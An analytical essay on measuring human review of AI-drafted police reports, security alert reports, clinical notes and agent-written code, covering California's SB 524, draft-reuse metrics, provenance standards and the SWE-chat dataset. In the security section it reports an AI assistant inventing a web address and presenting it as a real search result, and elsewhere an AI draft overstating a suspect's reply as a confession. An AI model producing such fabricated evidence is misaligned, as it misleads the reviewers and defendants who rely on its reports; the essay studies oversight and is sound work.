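Some summaries describe the law as stricter than it is. LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), a law firm's update for public agencies, states that agencies must retain all drafts and that the audit trail must identify who made edits. Both requirements were in an earlier version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025) as the Senate amended it in March, but neither is in the enacted text.

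By July the bill covered only the first draft. The analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 524 (Arreguín)* (2025), shows how the confusion could arise. Its summary lists two items in the audit trail, as the enacted version does, but the amendment printed further down still lists three. An agency that follows a summary overstating the requirement will only keep more than it has to, but a defence lawyer who relies on one may ask for records that never existed.

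The Utah Legislature had already passed a simpler law, *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or SB 180, which took effect on 7 May 2025. It covers any generative AI and applies to other police records as well as reports, but it doesn't require agencies to keep anything except the finished document.

| | California bill, March 2025 | California law | Utah's SB 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
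| Notice of AI use | On each page | On each page or in the text | In the report or record |
| Officer's confirmation | None | Reviewed the contents; facts are true and correct | Read and reviewed for accuracy |
| Drafts to keep | All drafts and all changes | First AI draft | None |
| Audit trail | AI user, anyone who made changes, footage | AI user, footage | None |

PORAC had lobbied for the cuts. Its president, Brian Marvel, argued in KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* that keeping and labelling every AI-generated version would have burdened short-staffed forces and created broad liability. PORAC also warned that people could mistake a clerical error in keeping drafts for deliberate misconduct.

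The cost argument is weak if it is about storing a few pages of text. The California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 524 (Arreguín)* (2025), puts the possible statewide cost of the later version of the bill at over $150,000 across about 600 agencies, or roughly $250 each. The liability argument is stronger, because a lawyer could ask about every missing interim version.

PORAC's other complaint was that a label on every page would make a report look unreliable even if the officer had hardly used the AI. Keeping the first draft partly addresses this, because an officer who rewrote most of it can prove it.

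The public defenders who sponsored the bill mistakenly told legislators that Draft One already had everything the law required and that departments would only need to adjust the settings. Axon had chosen not to store the first draft, which the law required departments to keep. After the governor signed the bill, the Fresno police told KVPR that they were still working with their vendor on how to preserve it.

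### Comparing a draft sentence with the signed sentence

Suppose an officer goes to a hardware shop where the manager accuses a customer, Mr Cole, of pushing him. On the recording, the officer asks Cole whether he pushed the manager, and Cole answers, "Yeah, yeah, listen." In this invented case, the AI's first draft contains this sentence:

Mr Cole confirmed that he had pushed the manager.

The signed report has a longer one:

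Mr Cole confirmed that he had pushed the manager, and he stepped toward me with his fists clenched.

With only the signed report, a reader can't tell where either claim came from. The first draft shows that "confirmed" was the AI's word and that the officer kept it. EFF had raised this worry, that a "yeah" that only meant "I'm listening" might end up as a confession. The clenched fists were not in the draft, so that claim came from a person, presumably the officer, and not from the AI.

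The comparison doesn't show whether the officer checked the recording. An officer who replayed the answer three times and decided that Cole had admitted the push would leave the same two sentences as an officer who signed without reading. If the officer had changed "confirmed" to "said 'yeah' when I asked", that would be good evidence that they had noticed the problem, but they could have noticed it from memory without checking the recording.

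A reviewer can use the audit trail to find the right recording, which is better evidence of what Cole said than either sentence. Another log might help show what the officer did. According to EFF, Axon's user log records when an officer opens a piece of evidence, so an entry between the draft and the signature would suggest that the officer went back to the file. But the officer could have opened the file without listening to it, and California's law doesn't require agencies to keep that entry.

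The first draft can also mislead a reviewer about who introduced a claim. Draft One now prompts officers to type or dictate extra details before it generates the draft, and the model works them into the narrative. If the officer had mentioned the clenched fists at that stage, they would appear in the first draft and look like the AI's invention. Axon doesn't store what the officer typed or dictated, and the audit trail shows only that the officer supplied something.

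If a sergeant had added the clenched fists, the stricter bill of March 2025 would have required a record of the change and the sergeant's name. The enacted law requires the name of the person who used the AI and the signature of the officer who prepared the report, so a second editor's name can go unrecorded.

Cole's lawyer would need still more to challenge the word "confirmed". *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a paper on AI systems that analyse police video, lists what is needed to contest an AI-generated claim: knowledge that AI generated it, the footage and the interval it cites, the model version, the output log, and the error rates for the recording conditions. California's law provides the notice, the footage and one piece of output, but doesn't require the interval, the model version or any error rate. The paper notes that the police hold the footage and logs, and that defendants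 see them only through disclosure. Section 13663 requires the agency to keep the draft but creates no new right to see it.

### How Draft One changed

Axon announced a setting for December 2025 that keeps the original AI draft. The setting is off by default so that the software doesn't store drafts before a department has updated its policies. When it is on, authorised staff can download the drafts as plain text and search for them by user or recording, or by report in Axon's own records system. The saved version leaves out planted errors, headers and footers, which the software adds later. Axon still doesn't save the versions that the officer edits.

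This is roughly what California's law requires, but it isn't entirely clear which draft counts as the first. Before inserting a draft into a report, an officer can ask for a shorter or longer one, add details, or discard it. Axon defines the original as the initial version that the user reviews before inserting it, and the guide doesn't specify what happens when there are several. The law refers to "the first draft created". If the software kept only the draft the officer inserted, a reviewer could miss an error that the officer had fixed by generating the narrative again. The log of draft requests would at least show that the officer had requested more than one.

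Departments can also lose drafts that they meant to keep. An optional setting deletes a draft along with the recordings it was based on, and Axon warns departments not to use it if they have to keep reports longer than recordings. A California department that used it anyway could break the law through an automatic deletion. In Axon's records system, redacting a narrative under a partial sealing order also deletes the original draft unless someone has downloaded it first. New log entries record downloads, deletions and changes to the retention settings, so an auditor should be able to tell whether a draft is missing because someone deleted it.

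### Policies and disputes since the law took effect

A California police department must have a policy even if its officers never use AI, so having one is poor evidence that the department has any AI drafts to keep. The San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), an order from 31 December, sets out the new law and states that the department doesn't authorise any generative AI program to write reports. The department's second order, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use and Prohibitions* (2026), warns officers that chatbots are unreliable and that anything they enter may become public. The El Segundo Police Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Police Reports* (2026), a training bulletin about standards that "prohibit or strictly limit" AI-generated content, repeats the legal requirements.

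Departments elsewhere are still adopting the technology. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number doing so in Michigan.

In January 2026, the Utah senator behind SB 180 introduced another bill, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026). It would make agencies publish which safeguards their software offers, including minimum edits and planted errors, and whether officers can switch them off. This would be useful to someone comparing drafts with reports, because if an officer changed 10% of a draft, it matters whether the software would have accepted less.

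Defence lawyers have started to use the missing drafts in court. In Palm Beach County, the sheriff's office could list its AI-assisted reports but could not separate the AI's words from the officers'. Criminal Legal News' *How AI Integration Used by Law Enforcement Fails the Public* reports that defence lawyers Scott Skier and Nellie King have cited the lack of an audit trail there to attack the credibility of officers' testimony. It is not yet clear how much weight judges will give a missing draft, particularly in a state whose law never required the police to keep one.

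### The missing comparison of drafts with final reports

Axon's *FAQ* (2025) on "edit analysis" describes a method for comparing drafts with submitted reports in bulk. A language model removes personal details and summarises what officers corrected, deleted or added. The FAQ dates from June 2025, when departments could not retrieve the original drafts. Axon evidently had access to both versions at some point in the process, at least for participating agencies. The FAQ contains no results.

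Another study by Axon compares 59 narratives that officers wrote alone with 59 that they produced with Draft One. All 118 are finished narratives, so comparing their quality wouldn't show how many errors in the AI's drafts the officers had removed or missed.

Independent researchers have mostly measured time. According to the Assembly privacy committee, the only randomised trial, by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues, found no measurable difference in how long officers spent on reports. But Axon told Proof News for *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* that Draft One had saved 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 incident reports in its first year, or 22 minutes each. Time is a poor measure of oversight, because an officer who takes as long as before may be checking the draft against the recording or just filling in the gaps.

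California departments that keep first drafts can now make the comparison themselves. They could take a random sample of reports, mark every factual claim that officers kept from the AI's draft, and have someone check those claims against the recordings. Measuring the share of text that officers kept would be quicker, but it wouldn't show whether that text was accurate. In Mr Cole's case, it would count "confirmed" as a word the officer kept, without checking it against the recording.

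## Security analysts' reports and the share of AI text they keep

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe an AI assistant they built for a large university's security operations centre, the team that watches its networks for signs of attack. They compared large numbers of the assistant's draft reports on security alerts with the versions analysts signed. Draft reuse, the share of the AI's text that survived, had a median of 96.7%. The drafts may have been good, or the analysts may have signed them without checking; draft reuse doesn't distinguish between the two.

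Two doctoral students worked in the centre as analysts for 14 months and designed the assistant, called the Companion, to fit the job. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, but an analyst still has to look each one up in several systems. Given a ticket (the record of one alert), the Companion searches the network logs, checks outside addresses against threat databases and traces the internal address to a device and its owner. It then drafts a report with a verdict, a recommended action and the evidence. It can't change anything in the systems it searches. The analyst files the final report under their own name.

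The study covers 108 tickets from the end of April to the end of July 2026. Six analysts took part, but three handled 100 of the tickets. The analysts chose when to use the Companion, so they may not have used it on alerts they expected it to get wrong.

### How the researchers calculated draft reuse

The score comes from a function in RapidFuzz, a free software library for comparing texts. The function reduces each text to a list of its different words, counting each word once, and builds three strings:

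- S: the words that both texts contain, in alphabetical order
- D: S followed by the words found only in the draft
- R: S followed by the words found only in the report

draft reuse = the highest of sim(S, D), sim(S, R) and sim(D, R)

sim(x, y) = 100 × 2M ÷ (length of x + length of y)

M is the largest number of characters that x and y have in common in the same order, not necessarily side by side.

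Suppose a draft reads "laptop 14 contacted a malicious domain" and the analyst changes "malicious" to "harmless". The shared words form a 28-character string, and adding "harmless" brings it to 37. The highest of the three similarities is 100 × (2 × 28) ÷ (28 + 37), or 86%, although the analyst has reversed the finding.

Draft reuse is therefore not really the share of the draft that the analyst kept. If every word of the report also occurs in the draft, the score is 100%, even if the analyst kept only one paragraph in ten. Word order doesn't affect the score either, so "the laptop attacked the server" and "the server attacked the laptop" count as identical.

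A report can score well above zero even when the analyst wrote it independently of the draft. The ten reports written this way had a median score of 51.3%, and about a quarter of them scored 74% or more. Banstola and colleagues explain that the report and the draft describe the same incident, so they contain the same addresses, device names and alert signatures. Shared stock phrases would also raise the score.

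The formula probably raises this floor, because it matches letters as well as words. For example, "Aluminum" and "Catalan", a pair from the documentation of Abydos, another text-matching library, score 40% by the formula above because both contain a, l and n in that order. The lowest score in the study, 27.5%, is well below the usual level for a rewritten report, probably because a very short report was compared with a long draft. A big difference in length leaves fewer letters to match.

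### Two peaks and a misleading median

The two researchers also read each draft next to the filed report and classified what the analyst had done with the text.

| What the analyst did | Tickets | Median draft reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the draft text verbatim | 35 | 99.6% |
| Used part of it | 63 | 91.5% |
| Wrote the report independently | 10 | 51.3% |
| All tickets | 108 | 96.7% |

Most scores are close to 100%, with a smaller cluster around 50%. Fifty-nine tickets scored at least 95%, 28 scored below 75%, and only 21 fell in between. Analysts mostly decided whether to use a draft, and seldom rewrote much of the ones they used.

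The median falls inside the larger cluster and doesn't reveal the smaller one. Because 59 of the 108 tickets scored 95% or above, the median would have stayed above 95% even if the analysts had written the other 49 reports from scratch. The low scores do pull down the mean, to 85.5%, but it falls in the sparse region between the clusters, so few reports have scores near it. A supervisor would learn more from the counts in the table.

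### Keeping the text but not the judgement

Analysts kept at least some of the Companion's text on 91% of tickets, but they kept its verdict on 67% and its recommendation on 69%. The 69% overstates how often analysts accepted a proposed action, because it includes 38 tickets on which the Companion had found nothing wrong and there was no action to remove. Of the 70 drafts with an uncertain or malicious verdict, analysts deleted the proposed action from 34, almost half.

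Those deletions hardly change the draft reuse score, which has a median of 94.2% for the 34 reports and 97.2% for the rest. Whether to cut off someone's laptop is arguably the most important decision in the report, but it takes up only a sentence or two. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* criticizes similarity scores for medical notes for a similar reason: they give a total for each note without identifying what changed.

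Some of the changed verdicts depended on local knowledge. The Companion called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same web service, which makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Attackers use it, but so do students with hobby projects, and the analysts knew how common that was on their network. These decisions were probably sound, though no independent expert checked them. The analysts also deleted the Companion's statement of uncertainty from 26 reports, so a reader of the filed version wouldn't know that the Companion had been uncertain.

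### Student auditors and their unedited reports

The analysts had a professional reason to care about their reports. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), Park, Barreto and colleagues studied people with less at stake, 71 students on one course at a US university, most of whom had never tested an AI system for failures. The students were asked to get a shopping chatbot to give unsafe, biased or false answers and to report what they found. Each student worked for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with it, and about half had the AI help first.

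In the assisted sessions, one AI tool suggested attacks, a second flagged possible failures in the chatbot's answers, and a third drafted the report. Students submitted 150 of the 160 reports from these sessions unchanged. The median report was 52 words long, compared with 16 when students wrote their own, so a manager who judged thoroughness by length would have preferred the AI-drafted reports.

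The students also chose the same failure category as the AI on 264 of the 275 answers it flagged, or 96%. Yet they counted only 51 of all 310 assisted attempts as successful attacks, so in most cases where the categories matched, the student had not agreed that the chatbot failed. As in the security centre, people kept the AI's text more often than they accepted its judgement.

Some participants found the tool useful, and one said it had repeatedly caught safety failures they would have missed. Others complained that it flagged harmless answers. A student who felt more connected to the reports they had written alone said of the assisted session, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". Participants had 12 minutes to find as many failures as possible, so they had little reason to polish their reports. The 94% acceptance rate may therefore not apply to auditors whose reputations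 and jobs depend on their reports.

### Signs of checking in the security records

The security centre's records contain better evidence of oversight than the reuse score. On 51 of the 108 tickets, the analyst added at least one screenshot that the Companion had not captured, which suggests they had opened a source themselves. On 12 tickets, analysts supplied details about a device, user or network traffic that the Companion's searches had not found. One analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from, and it turned out that the Companion had invented it and presented it in the draft like a genuine search result.

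Analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message on only 17 tickets. This count may understate their supervision, because they may have done much of their checking without conversation. From late May, the Companion attached a screenshot of each page it had consulted, so an analyst could compare a claim with its source without repeating the search. Use of the Companion rose soon afterwards. The beginners in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* couldn't check one draft's mention of chili sauce this way, because it came from a video's YouTube description, which the editing screen didn't show.

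High reuse can also result from more human direction. Analysts could write their own standing instructions for the Companion that specified which steps to take and how to lay out the report. The median score was 98.2% on the 55 tickets that used such instructions and 69.8% on the 38 that used the original ones. The comparison isn't controlled, since the assistant changed over the summer and some analysts used it far more than others. But an analyst who has already specified the report they want has less to edit, and a reviewer who sees only the draft and the final version would miss that contribution.

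### Time spent on a draft

An analyst who files a long draft ten seconds after receiving it can't have checked it. The security study's timing data are too crude to detect such cases, because they cover the whole period from when the analyst loads the ticket to when they close it, including the Companion's own work and any interruptions. The median time was 11.5 minutes and the longest was about five days.

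Hospital record systems provide better timing data, because they log when a clinician opens a patient's message, starts a reply and sends it. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) used these logs to study 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital. The clinicians saw the patient's message and an AI draft, and could start from the draft or from a blank reply. The table gives median times in seconds, so the first two columns don't add up to the third.

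| How the clinician replied | Before starting the reply | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank reply | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| From the draft, under 10% match | 54 | 100 | 171 |
| From the draft, 10% match or more | 53 | 74 | 153 |

Clinicians who used the draft took about 20 seconds longer before they started, roughly the time it takes to read a typical 50-word draft, which suggests they read it. But those who discarded most of the draft had spent no longer on this step than those who kept more, so the reading time doesn't distinguish a careful check from a quick look. The hospital required clinicians to review every message before sending it, so a sent message counts as reviewed even if the clinician didn't review it.

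The overlap scores in this study depend heavily on the measure used. For the 302 replies in the middle row, one standard measure of shared words gave 58% and another gave 1%. Replies written from scratch still had a median overlap of 16% with the unused draft, a much lower baseline than in the security study.

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence for both explanations of high reuse from one experiment. Nine eye surgeons in India answered common questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing an AI draft. They changed only 34 of the 144 drafts. Other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, rated the draft-based answers as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than those written from scratch, so most of the drafts were probably good.

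One surgeon didn't change advice to wait a week before washing one's hair, although he would have told a patient to wait two weeks. He kept it because it was "not completely wrong". An unedited sentence therefore doesn't prove that the reader agreed with it, even if they noticed a difference from their own advice.

Answers took 27.9 seconds on average with a draft and 52.0 without one. Those with edited drafts took 50.2 seconds, so those with unedited drafts must have averaged about 21. That is enough time to read a short answer once but hardly enough to look anything up. A surgeon who does at least ten cataract operations a week may not need to, so the same 21 seconds would be more worrying from a trainee.

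How much AI text people keep also depends on personal habit. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in AI-drafted visit notes, but individual averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, partly because the physicians worked in different specialties. A sudden change in one physician's editing is therefore probably more informative than a comparison with a colleague who rewrites most of each draft.

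Asking people whether they checked AI text is easier than timing them. Clinicians in the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported that they verified 70% of AI-drafted content on average. The survey relies on the clinicians' own estimates and can't distinguish experts who sensibly concentrate on risky passages from people who have become complacent.

### Sources opened and errors caught

A log of the sources someone opened is stronger evidence than the time they spent, but opening one source may not be enough to catch a defect. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) includes an experiment in which an AI model checked drafts based on company accounts. With no look-ups allowed, the model caught none of the 25 defective drafts. It caught 32% with one look-up, 48% with three and all of them with nine. When the researchers told it that only 3% of drafts were defective, although 30% were, it made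 about seven fewer look-ups per draft. Human reviewers may behave differently, but a manager who praises a tool's reliability could plausibly have the same effect on them.

Planted errors test the reviewer directly, because the experimenter knows which drafts are wrong. Axon's police software plants absurd sentences, which are easier to catch than believable errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

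The security centre let only its more experienced analysts use the Companion, to reduce the risk of missed errors. The mammogram results suggest that this was sensible but not enough. Those results can't be used to estimate the centre's error rate, because radiologists judging an image face a different task from analysts who can look up an address.

A planted false statement also can't test whether a reviewer would notice something missing. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about legal drafting, points out that nothing in a draft reveals an important precedent it has left out, so someone has to redo the research to find the omission. The same is true of a security report that leaves out a second infected laptop.

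For this reason, the most useful addition to the security study would be to hire independent analysts to redo some of the tickets, as Banstola and colleagues suggest. These analysts could start with the tickets behind the 35 reports that reproduced the Companion's text verbatim, and should work without seeing its drafts. If they reached the same findings, the high reuse would suggest that the drafts were good. If they found errors or omissions in the signed reports, the screenshots and search logs would help show whether the original analysts had looked at the evidence.

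## Coding sessions linked to the code they produced

Most software teams keep a history of their work in Git, a program that stores each commit (a saved change to the project) with its date, its author and a short message. The command `git blame` shows which commit last changed each line of a file. But an AI agent can write hundreds of lines of code in a conversation that Git never stores, so the history doesn't show what anyone asked for.

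Suppose a council developer, Asha, asks a coding agent for a function that charges 20p a day for late library books. The agent writes 16 lines, including a maximum fee of £10 that Asha never mentioned. She commits them with the message "Add late fees". If someone later wonders why the maximum is £10, `git blame` will show Asha's name, and they will probably assume that she or the council chose the figure.

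The name on a commit is poor evidence of who wrote the code. *AgenTag* (2026) points out that some developers run agents on their own computers and submit the results under their own accounts. The paper presents a program designed to identify the agent from the submission, but the code changes contributed almost nothing to its accuracy. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) examined 200 pull requests (changes that a developer proposes for others to review) that a research dataset had labelled as human work. They estimate that 5.5% contained visible signs that an AI tool had written the code or the description, but they could not detect AI use that left no trace.

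GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, has dealt with the problem for its own cloud agent. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), each of the agent's commits names Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. The commit message also contains a permanent link to the session log.

### An Agent Trace record, field by field

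Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a proposed open standard that would let any coding tool record which lines came from an AI and from which conversation. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published version 0.1.0 in January 2026. A record of Asha's function might look like this:

| Field | Example | Meaning | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | `a1b2c3d4…` | The commit to which the line numbers refer | No |
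| File | `src/fees.py` | Where the code is in the project | Yes |
| Line range | 10–25 | The lines that the conversation produced | Yes |
| Contributor type | `ai` | Human, AI, mixed or unknown | No |
| Model | `anthropic/claude-opus-4-5-20251101` | The model that wrote the lines | No |
| Conversation link | A web address | Where to find the conversation | No |
| Content hash | `murmur3:9f2e8a1b` | A short code computed from the text of the lines | No |

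Every record also needs a version number, an identifier and a time. If one conversation produced several blocks of code in a file, the record lists the conversation once with several line ranges. A range can have its own contributor, for example when one agent hands over to another. The label "mixed" covers both AI code edited by a human and human code edited by an AI, so it doesn't show who made the last edit.

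Few fields are compulsory, so a valid record can be nearly useless to an auditor. Cursor's example of a minimal record shows only that an AI wrote lines 1–50 of a file. It doesn't identify the model or the commit the line numbers refer to, and it has no link to the conversation, which an auditor would need to find out where the £10 came from.

### A function that moves twenty lines down

A colleague of Asha's later moves her function below another one in the file, from lines 10–25 to lines 30–45. The record still gives lines 10–25 because its line numbers refer to the original commit.

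Normally, a tool uses `git blame` to find the commit that last touched a line, then looks up the record for that commit. After a cut and paste, though, `git blame` may return the colleague's commit, which has no AI conversation attached. The tool can use the content hash instead. The original range was 16 lines long, so the tool computes a hash for every run of 16 consecutive lines in the current file. The hash of lines 30–45 matches the one in the record, so the tool can still attribute those lines to Asha's conversation.

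If the colleague had only inserted 20 lines of comments above the function, `git blame` would still lead to Asha's commit, but the tool would have to convert line 30 back to line 10 before searching the record.

The hash matches only if the text is unchanged. If the colleague lowers the maximum fee to £5, it no longer matches, although 15 of the 16 lines are exactly as the agent wrote them. Reformatting could also break the match, since the specification doesn't define whether the hash ignores spaces.

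Identical text causes the opposite problem, because it has the same hash no matter who typed it. Rahman and colleagues had a similar problem with a tracker that follows individual lines through moves and renames. In a hand-checked sample, it missed 34 of 133 modified lines, and 24 of the missed lines had an identical line elsewhere in the same file. A match on 16 lines is much less likely to be a coincidence than a match on one.

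When a tracker that relied on line numbers alone marked a line as modified, it was right only 35.9% of the time, compared with 98.7% for the tracker that followed the line itself.

### What Agent Trace leaves out

Cursor's specification deliberately excludes legal ownership, the training data behind the AI's output, and any judgement of the code's quality. It also leaves where to store the records, and how to handle operations that rewrite a project's history, up to each tool's developers. The lack of a standard way to handle rewrites could matter a lot in practice, because Git gives a rewritten commit a new identifier, and a record that refers to the old one may no longer lead to a commit.

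There is no field for human review either, a gap Xexéo also found in W3C's provenance model. Asha's function would have the same record whether she tested it for a week or never ran it. There is also no field for a digital signature, which would let an auditor detect later changes to the record.

The record links to the conversation but does not contain it. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, supports the standard, and its post *Agent Trace* (2026) presents linking as an advantage. Conversations can be too long to store in the record, and keeping them elsewhere helps keep personal information out of it. But an auditor then depends on whoever hosts the conversation. If the host deletes it, the auditor will know that an AI wrote the £10 limit but not whether Asha requested it.

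Adoption of the standard is at an early stage. In April 2026, the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) rated it "Assess" and listed support from the coding tools Cline and OpenCode and an implementation called Git AI.

### How Entire stores the conversation

The tool Entire keeps the conversation in Git with the code. *The Entire CLI* (Scarlett, 2026), the company's account of the tool, explains that it does this because a list of changed lines doesn't show what the developer asked for, which alternatives the agent tried, or where a person changed its output.

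Entire installs hooks, small commands that the coding agent and Git run automatically at certain moments. When the agent finishes a turn, Entire saves a temporary snapshot of the project outside the developer's normal history. When the developer commits, Entire copies the transcript, prompts and other details into a permanent checkpoint on a separate branch (a parallel line of history). It also adds a line such as `Entire-Checkpoint: a3b2c4d5e6f7` to the commit message. Entire's documentation page *Checkpoints* explains that the logs then upload automatically with the code.

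With Entire installed, someone puzzled by the £10 limit could go from the line to Asha's commit, from the commit to the checkpoint, and from there to her prompt. An experimental command, `entire why`, does this in one step. Entire can also have an AI model summarise each session, but the summaries can contain errors, so they are worth checking against the transcript.

Entire works out who wrote which lines by comparing the project's files each time the developer sends a prompt. It counts any change since the agent's last turn as the developer's. Danjou, an outside engineer who went through the source code with help from Claude Code, gives an example in *How Entire Works Under the Hood*. The agent wrote 150 lines, and the developer added 25 and modified 10. The agent's share is 85.7% (150 of 175), which leaves out the 10 modified lines.

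This method is reasonable if Entire can track all the AI tools in use. It can't track a chatbot in a browser, and it doesn't support Copilot in the VS Code editor. If Asha pasted in code from either of them between two prompts, the method would count that code as her own.

Squashing, which combines several commits into one, can also break the link between commit and log. Scarlett writes that the link can survive squashing, while Danjou writes that squashing destroys it. The outcome depends on the settings. Entire warns that the hosting service GitLab drops the checkpoint line by default when it squashes commits, but a project can keep the line by changing its message template.

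If a log fails to upload, the code goes through anyway, so a commit can refer to a log that never left the developer's laptop. Developers can also attach a session by hand later. This is useful when a hook has failed, but it gives them some control over which conversations an auditor will find.

In a public project, the logs are public by default. Entire tries to remove passwords and other secrets, but describes this as best-effort. A project can store the logs in a separate private repository instead.

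### SWE-chat and its two measures of reuse

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset built at Stanford University from these public logs. By September 2026 the dataset contained almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and 707 repositories (a repository holds one project's code and history). The agent was Claude Code in 68.8% of sessions.

To follow the AI's code, the researchers replayed every edit the agent made to a file and tagged each line as either the agent's or already there. They then compared the result with the committed version and calculated two rates:

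coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit ÷ all lines the agent produced

code survival rate = agent lines in the commit ÷ agent lines present when the agent finished

Suppose an agent writes 100 lines and then replaces 20 of them with 20 new ones. It has produced 120 lines, of which 100 remain. The developer deletes 30 and commits the other 70 unchanged. Coding efficiency is 70 ÷ 120, or 58%, and the survival rate is 70 ÷ 100, or 70%. If the developer also adds 30 lines of their own, the agent has written 70% of the commit.

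That last percentage determines the "coding mode" of a session:

| Coding mode | Agent's share of committed lines | Share of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all AI-written ("vibe coding") | 99% or more | 41.1% |
| Mixed ("collaborative") | Above 0% but under 99% | 33.9% |
| Human-only | 0% | 25.0% |

"Human-only" is a slightly misleading name, because developers in these sessions also used an agent to explain code, look for bugs or run Git commands. If the agent found the bug and the developer typed the correction, the agent's share would be zero although it had done the difficult part.

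Vibe coding rose from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months, so 41.1% is an average over a period of rapid change. The mix of users also changed, and part of the increase may come from new participants who already worked this way.

Overall coding efficiency, the share of agent-produced lines that reached a commit, was 59.4%, up from 44.3% in the first release in April 2026. The rise may reflect better agents or changes in the dataset, which more than tripled in size while Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%. The calculation covers only the 47.7% of sessions that the researchers could match unambiguously to committed lines.

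Developers might delete AI code but reuse it in another form, so the researchers checked 100 deletions by hand. In 92 cases, the deleted code didn't reappear in the commit at all. In four it reappeared with few changes, and in the other four the committed code was somewhat similar.

### Why a high survival rate is hard to interpret

In the April release, coding efficiency was 59.0% in vibe-coding sessions and 38.2% in collaborative ones. Baumann and colleagues warn that the higher rate may mean either that the agent's output suited the task better or that users examined it less. Draft reuse in the security analysts' reports is ambiguous in the same way.

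The formulas make the problem worse, because the code survival rate can fail to reflect oversight at all. Suppose Asha spots the £10 limit and tells the agent to remove it, then commits the rewritten function unchanged. The survival rate is 100%, just as it would be if she had never read the code. Coding efficiency falls because the agent has produced more lines, but it would fall equally if the agent had found the mistake itself. The researchers note that agents usually overwrite their own code after the user objects, so some of this apparent inefficiency is probably useful supervision.

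The security results fit the explanation that vibe coders check less. The researchers ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known weaknesses, on the project before and after each commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 weaknesses per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.15 for collaborative commits and 0.12 for human-only ones.

These figures are inconclusive. Agents may write weaker code to begin with, or people may vibe-code different kinds of projects. A single rule about how projects refer to GitHub's automation scripts accounts for a third of the findings. The estimate also fell from roughly nine times the human-only rate in April to 3.8 times in September.

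Both measures stop at the commit, so they miss any later changes to the code. Rahman and colleagues followed 644,177 lines for at least five months after projects had accepted them. Code from agents that work under human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to go unmodified for longer than human code. For Devin, which works more autonomously, the result depended on the statistical method. Its code was modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses when the researchers treated every line as independent. That number fell to three when they accounted for lines in the same project often changing together.

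Line counts are also easy to distort. The researchers left out 205,180 lines of third-party or machine-generated code. About 197,000 of these came from pull requests by humans, and most were in a single file.

### Interruptions and pushback

SWE-chat contains signs of supervision that are more direct than surviving lines of code. In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on the coding mode. They pushed back after about 46% of prompts, and did one or the other on 50.2%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

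Interruptions are fairly easy to count because the log marks them. Some seem to be deliberate checks, in which developers read the agent's plan and stopped it before it changed any code. In 14.7% of interruptions, the agent had just signaled that its plan was finished, although this signal makes up only 0.1% of all its actions.

A language model identifies pushback by reading the conversation so far and judging whether the user's next message is a correction, a rejection, a failure report or none of these. Under its instructions, a change of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", counts as a correction. Pushback therefore doesn't always mean that the agent made a mistake or that the user was checking its work.

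Users pushed back at about the same rate in all three coding modes, which is some evidence that vibe coders pay attention. But a user can report that a button doesn't work without reading any code. Asha might complain three times about the colour of the fee notice and never find the £10 limit.

### Checking the model judges against people

Baumann and colleagues validated their model judges much more thoroughly than Bousmah validated LLMography. For each task that required reading prompts or sessions, two researchers refined written definitions until they agreed on 10 examples. They then labelled another 90 independently and discussed their disagreements to reach 100 agreed labels. They tested 9 to 11 models against these labels, with two to four versions of the instructions.

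| Task | Agreement between two people | Chosen model against the agreed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a prompt | 75.6% (kappa 0.71) | 76% |
| Type of pushback | 88.9% (kappa 0.83) | 67% |
| Pushback or not | 94.4% (kappa 0.89) | 79% |
| User's style over a session | 78.9% (kappa 0.66) | 69% |
| Session success, 0–100 | ICC 0.50 | ICC 0.60 |
| Type of software project | Not independent | 81% |
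| Project's intended audience | Not independent | 84% |

For the two project labels, the second person reviewed the first person's answers, so independent agreement could not be measured. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures agreement between numerical scores, and a value of 1 means that the raters gave identical scores.

The two people ranked the sessions by success in a fairly similar order (rank correlation 0.76). They agreed less on the scores themselves, so a 70 from one might mean the same as an 85 from the other. The model's higher ICC doesn't show that it judges better than a person, because the researchers compared it with the average of the two people's scores, and averaging reduces the effect of each person's scoring habits.

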